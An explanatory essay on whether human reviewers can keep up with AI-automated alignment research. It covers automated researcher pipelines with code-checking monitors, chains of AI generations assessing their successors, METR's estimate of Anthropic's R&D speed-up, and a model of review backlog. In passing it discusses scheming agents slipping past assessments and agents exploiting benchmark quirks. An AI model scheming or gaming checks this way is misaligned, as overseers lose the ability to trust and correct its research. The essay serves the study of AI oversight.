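# Whether human evaluators can keep pace with AI-driven alignment research

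## What human review of AI-produced alignment research is for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Alignment is separate from how capable a system is and from whether its user's wishes are good. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, an aligned system may be too weak to do its job, and a system that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

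Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers write tests for a particular failure, such as sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), then change the model's training and run the tests again. Some look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Others train a model to misbehave on purpose and see whether the usual checks catch it. Few people do this work. By Transformer's estimate, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its early language model GPT-1, and by 2025 the number had grown sixfold. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and people still have to decide which results to believe.

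### An automated researcher's working day

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes one set-up in detail. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one failure in one small open model. Before they begin, four other agents read the research literature and write a shared survey with a recipe for each known method.

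Each of the five agents then repeats a cycle. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of the group's scores so far, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up its first choice as a short paper, with the training objective, the data, the settings and at least five references. It does this before it has any results, so that it cannot change its stated reasoning to fit them. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code and rejects the method if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor compares the paper with the code. Once both approve, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, a separate program scores the new model, and the agent posts the result and the code to a forum where the other four can build on them. The next cycle starts in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on earlier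 attempts carried over.

This goes on for up to 48 hours. By the end the group has roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 across all their runs. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers offered ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because chance inflates the best of 150 noisy measurements.

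People chose the ten failures, inspected samples from each benchmark by hand before accepting it, and wrote the rules. The loop could then run without them until it was time to read the results. According to the team, a person could not check every method by rerunning it. This is partly why the agents write short papers, so that someone can at least read what an agent tried and why.

### Why companies plan to hand the work over

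The plan to build such agents goes back to 2022, when Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a smaller goal than solving alignment outright. He wanted a "minimal viable product", the simplest AI system aligned and able enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. The system would not need to surpass the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let a laboratory turn computing power, and so money, into alignment progress. Leike relied on the claim that evaluating research is often easier than producing it. He also warned that day-to-day alignment work looks much like ordinary machine-learning work, so an AI system good at alignment research might speed up machine learning in general first.

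OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI set a four-year limit and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date.

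OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the company never delivered the promised computing power, though his sources were unnamed.

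Leike kept pursuing the idea after the team ended, and he now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of the team's research code, ran standard experimental routines mostly on its own, did most of the reading of model transcripts, and had passed the team's own interview on research brainstorming. This is a manager's account of his own group, and Leike has favoured the approach for years. He still describes the goal much as he did in 2022, as a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do that research well.

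In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the fullest argument for handing alignment research to AI. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI, and in the other it speeds up the work of making that AI safe. If the capabilities loop runs fast while safety work waits on people, who are slow and scarce, people run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to be small or developers hold back. AI companies fear that without a handover humanity will get "left in the dust", as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, puts it in Transformer's article.

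Carlsmith adds an argument that does not depend on a race. Building an aligned human-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people may manage the first even if they could not manage the second unaided. The argument leaves open whether people could tell that the researcher they had built was aligned. Carlsmith treats this evaluation problem as one of the main ways the project could fail, and he also considers slowing AI development important.

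He also separates having such a researcher from what he calls "hand-off", when people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Before hand-off, a laboratory could let an automated programme run while people read the work as it appears and step in only when something looks wrong. Human review has a purpose only at this stage, and it has to catch most real errors while raising few false alarms.

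### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some research is much easier to review than other research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, builds on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as a proof or a benchmark score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with such a task. A weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, and nine Claude agents looked for ways to improve the teaching. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could with the best possible training. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anyone competent who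 has the data and code can recompute such a score.

A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it. One example is judging what the 0.97 score implies for supervising a real, much larger model. Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, in its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company suspects this reflects the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with a simple scoring method. A sceptic could equally conclude that the agents had exploited quirks of the small models, which Anthropic reports they tend to do. The 0.97 score is consistent with both explanations.

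A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to state the rule, so that task is fuzzy but not hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues class combining related evidence as hard to supervise. Suppose three honesty tests would each pass a deceptive model one time in ten. All three would pass it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if they shared the same blind spot. The reviewer sees three passes either way, and has to estimate how much the tests have in common, usually with little evidence.

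Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research falls into each class. Leike stresses how much the field has made measurable, and says that decisions of taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. He also concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. Bowkis and colleagues answer, in effect, that crisp tasks also involve judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous response. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the share of time spent on judgement is a poor measure of how much depends on it. A choice that takes a minute may determine what the results of a week of computing mean.

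### Each generation assessing the next

This research produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be safe. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's considered opinion. Bowkis and colleagues write it as a probability, P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A useful assessment has to be calibrated, so that claims given a 99% probability are true about 99 times in 100, and the risk it reports has to be low.

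In their sketch of the handover, which draws on Leike, Carlsmith and others, developers start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to develop alignment techniques for Agent 1 and assess it. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. The hope is that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for the current agent to deal with the next one. Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's own research well enough to assess the generation after it.

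In a small trial of one step, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early, only partly aligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability. In about 60 hours the weaker model tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, stands at 72%. Because the audit was the given measure of success, nobody had to do the harder task of deciding whether it was the right one to trust.

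Humans judge Agent 0 before the cycle starts, because no earlier agent can assess it, and they decide each time whether an assessment is good enough to act on. Between these points, the human role shrinks as the agents improve. The table follows the two stages that Bowkis and colleagues sketch.

| Step | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study | People set targets and directions | Agents propose directions and new measures; people steer and allocate resources |
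| Running experiments | Agents run fairly open-ended tasks | Agents run them |
| Interpreting results | People judge whether a finding holds outside the experiment and whether a better score means a better model | Agents interpret; people evaluate what the agents report |
| Assembling the overall assessment | People assemble it from human and AI work | Agents increasingly assemble it; people evaluate it |

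Mistakes carry forward in such a chain. If the team had a 5% chance of clearing a scheming agent at each step, independent of the other steps, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once over ten generations. Once cleared, a scheming agent helps produce the evidence about its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessments could mislead even if no agent schemes, because reviewers will miss certain kinds of honest error.

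Deference is acting on an AI system's research judgement without checking it independently. A researcher who runs AI-written plotting code unread defers in a small way. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deference on a much larger scale, where AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors and also make the strategic decisions. It treats this as increasingly hard to avoid as capabilities grow. Scalable oversight lies between full checking and full deference. It covers methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. In one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. OpenAI's 2023 plan already relied on AI help of this general kind, and Carlsmith calls it an open question how far such help can go. He doubts that it would let ordinary crowdworkers evaluate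 new research in string theory.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

When people say that reviewers must keep pace with AI research, they may mean any of three abilities. The first is judging whether a single experiment is sound and supports its stated conclusion. The second is judging what several hundred findings together imply about the next system. The third is continuing the research from where it stands if the team had to switch the AI agents off.

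Being able to judge single results lets reviewers catch a faulty experiment. An overall safety assessment consists of judging the body of results, so a decision to deploy depends on that judgment. The ability to resume the research without AI agents matters when a team has stopped trusting them, because a laboratory that cannot go on without its agents will find it hard to say no to them.

A team can have the first ability without the other two. For example, four experienced researchers might receive the output of a run like Chen and colleagues' run on sycophancy. One of them could pick a method, read the short paper, compare it with the code, repeat the half-hour of training and get the same score. She could then say with confidence that the method does what the paper claims, and her colleagues could do the same for any other method on the list.

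The laboratory's managers then want to know whether the runs on all ten failures together show that the next model is safe to deploy. To answer, the reviewers have to weigh facts that appear in no single paper. Almost all (98%) of the sycophancy methods relied on the same published technique. One Claude model proposed the methods, vetted the code and searched the records for cheating. The runs could not reveal failures for which nobody has written a benchmark. The four reviewers could be right to approve every method and still misestimate how safe the model is.

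Suppose, finally, that they find a reason to distrust the agents and shut them down. They would still have their skills, but they would inherit about 150 methods that grew more complicated during the run and often extend one another's code. The record of what failed would be scattered across a forum and the agents' own notes. They would also have to continue at human speed. Chen and colleagues gave the researchers they recruited up to eight hours to devise a method. At eight hours per method, four people would need seven and a half working weeks to devise as many methods as the agents tried in two days, before running any of them.

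People can also judge a body of research without being able to resume it. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at the later stage to that of a funding body, which evaluates the research it funds but could not do that research itself. As AI output grows, can a skilled team still judge a single result, judge the whole body of results, and resume the work without the AI? Lack of time, the volume of output and the difficulty of the research may weaken these three abilities at different rates, so a laboratory's assurance that people remain in charge of its alignment research may be true of one ability and false of another.

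## How fast AI is speeding up AI research

How soon reviewers fall behind depends first on how fast the research is growing. Until late 2026, most figures on that growth came from the companies doing the research. On 5 November 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns what models can do, so it bears on alignment research only indirectly.

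### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the working time of roughly two and a half people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, use of AI and training compute (the processing power used to train a model). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

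The main figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the scores of successive Anthropic models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval comes from one way of doing the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement draws on the internal evidence as well as the index. Most of the staff on the project settled on a doubling, with some disagreement, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

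Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another possibility it raised is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would seem to favour the higher figure.

Estimates of the speed-up also depend on models the public has never used, so an outsider who tested every released model could have missed the acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a release) gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The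 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise keeping its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline period, was unusually slow. It added that the estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has at times understated how much models' real-world impact grew.

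### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. Across METR's wider range, AI's contribution would be between about 0.2 and 1.6.

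In the interviews, staff told METR that research moves faster mainly because people work with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions have mattered less so far. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Staff estimates of their own gains are far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack channels, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised a staff survey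 for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Counts of output have a different weakness, which is that they can rise by more than productivity does. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI-written code can be longer than necessary, and engineers who can produce code easily may produce some that nobody would have bothered to write before.

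A simple model of AI progress gives a labour speed-up close to the one that staff report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a decomposition. A model's "effective compute" is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and architectures, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers. For growth rates, the product becomes a sum:

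growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of compute multipliers

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra growth has to come from the multipliers. Suppose compute and the multipliers had each contributed one unit a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, would require three from the multipliers. Cotra estimates that the increase needed is about 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

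Her next step concerns how researchers find the multipliers. They need ideas, and they need computing power to test them. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

rate of new multipliers ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If AI adds only labour, a rate *r* times higher takes *r*² times as much of it, so a rate 2 to 3 times higher takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She adjusts this upwards because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further gain takes more work than the last. The boost from AI must therefore keep growing to sustain the new pace. She guesses that the multiple is now about 10.

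Ten is close to the 12 that staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and METR discounts the polls behind the staff figure. The exponent of one half is also an assumption. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, a rate two to three times higher would take only 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour. With the weights reversed, it would take 8 to 27 times. Cotra's broader point is more secure than the number. Doubling overall progress takes more than twice the labour as long as research also depends on computing power and AI does not add to it.

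Human reviewers' workload depends more on how much research is done than on how fast models improve, because they have to read the code, experiments and write-ups, including those from work that leads nowhere. If AI lets Anthropic do ten times as much research and its models improve twice as fast, reviewers who read no faster than before will have closer to ten times as much to review than twice as much.

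The pace may also change again. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Forecasts had not done well either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

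### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

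Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and that it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

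His argument has some force, since competitors would want a list of what works best. But the redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. The public can compare the 1.9 with METR's alternative calculations, but METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speed-up to AI are missing, as Cotra points out. The link between the benchmark trend and automated research depends on that attribution. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

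Access to the withheld evidence did not settle the matter for METR either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR's staff could examine each piece and question the people who had produced it, but after eleven weeks they still disagreed about what the evidence showed as a whole, which is the kind of judgement an overall safety assessment requires.

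### What the companies report about themselves

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Yet the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

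METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

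The factor of two matters because Anthropic has tied a commitment to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards that more capable models require, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

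In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and Mowshowitz cites an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report and the policy show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it suspects may have been unusually slow. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, and the 1.9 figure would be smaller against a faster period. But progress that Anthropic expects also counts under the policy, so the company could meet the threshold based on a forecast for models it has not finished. Anthropic chooses both the baseline and the forecast. McCandlish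 has promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, reported in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped rate its own contribution.

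A rise in the share of projects that Claude leads is weak evidence that research is speeding up. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects with little effect on the pace if those projects were routine, and a company could double its pace with people leading every project if their tools were good enough. The index still matters to reviewers, because a researcher who has run an experiment already knows much of what a reviewer needs to ask about it, such as which runs failed or why the settings changed halfway through. When Claude leads the work, there may be no person who knows these things, and the reviewer then has to reconstruct them from the record.

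In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. The announcement gives a milestone and some idea of the supervision involved, but no rate of progress. OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express.

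### Whether alignment research is speeding up too

OpenAI's goal mentions alignment alongside deep learning, as if one system would advance both. This is plausible because, as Leike warns, day-to-day alignment work looks much like ordinary machine-learning work, so an agent that writes training code for one can write it for the other. But none of the figures above gives a separate rate for alignment research. METR's index covers verifiable tasks, and METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, less precisely specified tasks, which make up much of alignment research.

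*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues against assuming that the speed-up carries over to alignment research. It describes a "big" version of the claim behind the companies' plan to automate that research, in which progress is limited by how capable AI systems are. On this view, better models would make alignment research more productive, so it would scale up alongside the greater risks those models bring.

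Some researchers and forecasters who believe AI greatly speeds up research expect most alignment work to take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Their reasoning makes sense if productivity does depend heavily on model capability. Work done with weak models would then matter little compared with work done with strong ones, so most of the progress would come shortly before the models become too dangerous to rely on.

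The paper argues that useful progress on automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity, and that the main obstacles to doing such research in a meaningful way are structural barriers that a more intelligent model does not remove. If that is correct, a company cannot count on stronger models to produce the research when it needs it, and a company that leaves most of the work to a few critical months would lack the institutions to use that time.

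Such barriers could limit how much AI speeds up alignment research. Suppose that 30% of a project's time goes to steps that a smarter model does not shorten, such as waiting for permission to experiment on an unreleased model, or for managers to decide whether to act on a result. If AI does the other 70% ten times as fast, the project takes 37% as long, a speed-up of 2.7 times. An infinitely fast AI would speed it up 3.3 times. Capability research also has fixed steps, so alignment falls behind if its fixed share is larger.

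Nobody has measured that share, which is the weak point of both the paper's argument and the big claim. Companies can also change their institutions when they want to. A laboratory that can approve a capabilities experiment in an afternoon could presumably do the same for a safety experiment. Such barriers look permanent only if we assume the company's priorities won't change, though OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it promised suggests that this assumption is plausible.

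The more direct reply is that some alignment research has already sped up, as Chen and colleagues' runs and Leike's account of his own team suggest. Better models made this possible, which suggests that limited model capability was holding back at least part of the work. The reply is sound but limited, and it counts against the view that alignment research cannot be automated at all.

This evidence does less to weaken the position paper, which challenges the assumption that alignment research as a whole will scale with capability. The fast results come from narrow problems with a score attached. People had to set up those problems before the agents could begin, which is a modest form of the institutional capacity the paper discusses. Applying the results is slower and less certain, and Anthropic's production trial of its agents' best teaching method was inconclusive. Better evidence that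 alignment research as a whole scales with capability would be agents' findings reaching released models, or safety assessments becoming more accurate, at a rate that rose with each generation of models.

Research output can therefore grow much faster than progress. Agents might produce ten times as many alignment experiments while the field's understanding of its hard problems grew only slightly faster than before. Human reviewers would then have ten times the material to sort through for a small gain in knowledge. Human review may also be one of the structural barriers, because more capable research agents do not shorten it and may well lengthen it.

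### Measured, self-reported and unknown rates

| Figure | What it describes | Who produced it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, against the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's index and data | Measured, but 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices |
| About 80% | AI's share of that acceleration | METR | Expert judgement, with the reasons redacted |
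| About 10 times | Research labour needed for a doubling of progress | Cotra | Calculated from assumed weights |
| About 12 times | Individual productivity with the best internal model | Anthropic staff | Self-reported in informal polls |
| 8 times | Code shipped per engineer | Anthropic | Company's own count |
| Under 1% to 26% in six months | Share of research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic | Self-reported, rated by its own models |
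| No rate given | Ability to do research tasks worth a few days | OpenAI | Self-reported milestone |
| Unknown | Growth in alignment research, whether in output or in progress | Nobody in the works above | None |

An estimate of how far reviewers fall behind has to assume a value for the last row. A doubling in the volume of work is a cautious starting point, since doubling progress probably takes more than twice the labour. A tenfold increase is a plausible high case for the parts of alignment research that agents already run. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how many alignment experiments their agents complete each month and how many of those a person has checked, which wouldn't reveal how they train their models.

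## How quickly human review falls behind

Human reviewers can check only a limited amount of alignment research each week, whether AI agents double its volume or multiply it by ten. A short calculation shows roughly when output will exceed that limit, how fast unchecked work will then accumulate, and how long better tools would delay the backlog.

### Coverage, backlog and catch-up time

Take as one unit the research that a skilled person produces in a week. AI agents produce P units a week, and P doubles every d months. The laboratory employs H reviewers. Checking a unit takes a fraction v of the time a person would need to produce it, so a reviewer without help gets through 1/v units a week. Tools that speed up reviewing multiply this by m. The team can therefore check Hm/v units a week, and its review coverage, the share of new output it has time to check properly, is

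coverage = Hm / (vP)

with a ceiling of 100% for as long as the team can check more than the agents produce.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real laboratory. The agents start by producing 10 units of research a week, as much as ten human researchers, and double their output every four months. Five reviewers work without special tools (m = 1), and each needs half a day to check one unit, which is a week of one researcher's work (v = 0.1). Together they can check 50 units a week.

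At first the reviewers are busy one day in five. Output reaches their limit of 50 units a week after 4 × log₂(5) ≈ 9.3 months. Four months before that, half of their time is still free, so they get little warning.

| Months after the start | Output (units a week) | Coverage | Backlog (units) | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0 | none |
| 9.3 | 50 | 100% | 0 | none |
| 13.3 | 100 | 50% | 380 | 8 weeks |
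| 17.3 | 200 | 25% | 2,020 | 40 weeks |
| 21.3 | 400 | 12.5% | 6,150 | 123 weeks |

The backlog of work that no person has checked grows each week by the difference between output and review capacity. A year after output overtakes the team, coverage has fallen to one eighth. If the laboratory then switched off every agent, the five reviewers would need more than two years to read the backlog.

Catch-up time depends on surprisingly little. When T months have passed since output overtook capacity, it is, in months,

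catch-up time = (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1) − T

The formula for catch-up time does not include the number of reviewers, the effort each check takes or the quality of the tools. A team of ten would reach its limit four months later than a team of five. Its backlog would then grow twice as fast as the smaller team's, but it would also clear work twice as fast, so its catch-up time would follow the same curve four months later.

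The same holds for any single improvement. Doubling the reviewers' speed gives them exactly d more months, whether through software, better-written reports or hiring. A tenfold improvement adds d × log₂(10) months, which is 13 months in the example. Only an improvement that keeps compounding helps for longer.

| Change to the example | Output overtakes capacity after | Coverage after 24 months | Coverage after 36 months |
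|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 months | 8% | 1% |
| Review twice as fast, once | 13.3 months | 16% | 2% |
| Review ten times as fast, once | 22.6 months | 78% | 10% |
| Review speed doubles every 6 months | 27.9 months | 100% | 63% |
| Output doubles every 8 months instead of 4 | 18.6 months | 63% | 22% |

If review speed doubles every 6 months while output doubles every 4, coverage still halves every 12 months once the team has reached its limit. Coverage holds steady only if review tools improve as fast as the research agents do. This could happen, since both would run on the same underlying models. Human review also requires that the people using the tools still judge the work themselves, which is a separate question from speed.

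The model assumes that v, the time a check takes, stays constant, but research may become harder to check as agents improve. If v doubled every year, coverage in the example would halve every three months instead of every four. The model also assumes that output grows exponentially. Output might instead jump once and level off, which would be much easier to manage. If it doubled and then leveled off, the five reviewers would spend two days a week on checking. If it rose tenfold and then leveled off, coverage would settle at 50% and the backlog would grow by 50 units a week, so each year of output would add a year of reading to the backlog.

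Real agents can also start far above 10 units a week. One group of Chen and colleagues' agents scored about 150 methods in 48 hours. If a person needed two hours to check each method, keeping up with one such group running nonstop would take about 26 full-time reviewers. The two hours are a guess, but at half an hour per method it would still take six or seven.

Nobody needs to check all 150 methods if the laboratory uses only the best one. The damage a backlog can do therefore depends on what happens to results before a person reviews them.

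### Gated and ungated research

Research is gated if nobody uses a result until a person has checked it. Unreviewed results wait in a queue, which uses up time and computing power but misleads no one. However, the time people need for checking limits how far AI can speed up a project. Computer engineers call this kind of limit, set by the steps that can't be sped up, Amdahl's law. In the example, a person working without AI would need one week to produce a unit and a tenth of a week to check it, so five people would finish about 4.5 units a week. If AI did all the production instantly, the same five people could release 50 a week, 11 times as many. Improving the agents could not raise that figure further. If checking took half as long as producing, the maximum speedup would be a factor of three.

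In ungated research, agents build on results that no person has checked, and reviewers look at what they can afterwards. The work does not wait for reviewers, but errors can spread to later results. Suppose a finding rests on 40 earlier ones, coverage is 12.5%, and 2% of unchecked findings are wrong. About 35 of the 40 have had no human check, and the chance that at least one of the 40 is wrong is about 51%, if errors are independent and a proper review catches every error. A reviewer who then finds a mistake in an early result has to work out which later results depended on it, and some of those may need new experiments. The catch-up times in the table leave out this extra work, so they are probably too low for ungated research.

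They could also be too high, because a team that has stopped its agents can discard much of the backlog unread. Results that led nowhere need no review if no other results depend on them, but the team can skip them only if it has recorded which results depend on which.

Most arrangements combine gated and ungated work. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the agents build on one another's code without waiting for a person, and the gate comes at the end, when people decide whether to adopt the winning method. That is reasonable for a crisp task, because a person can measure the winner again and ignore the other 149 methods. A fuzzy question allows no such final measurement, so the reviewer has to go back through the backlog of unchecked steps.

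Laboratories have good reasons to remove human review steps where they can. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI cofounder, spent months tuning the training of a GPT-2 model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed. Karpathy concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", but he was talking about work with objective measures of success. He expects the gains to carry over poorly to domains that feel "softer".

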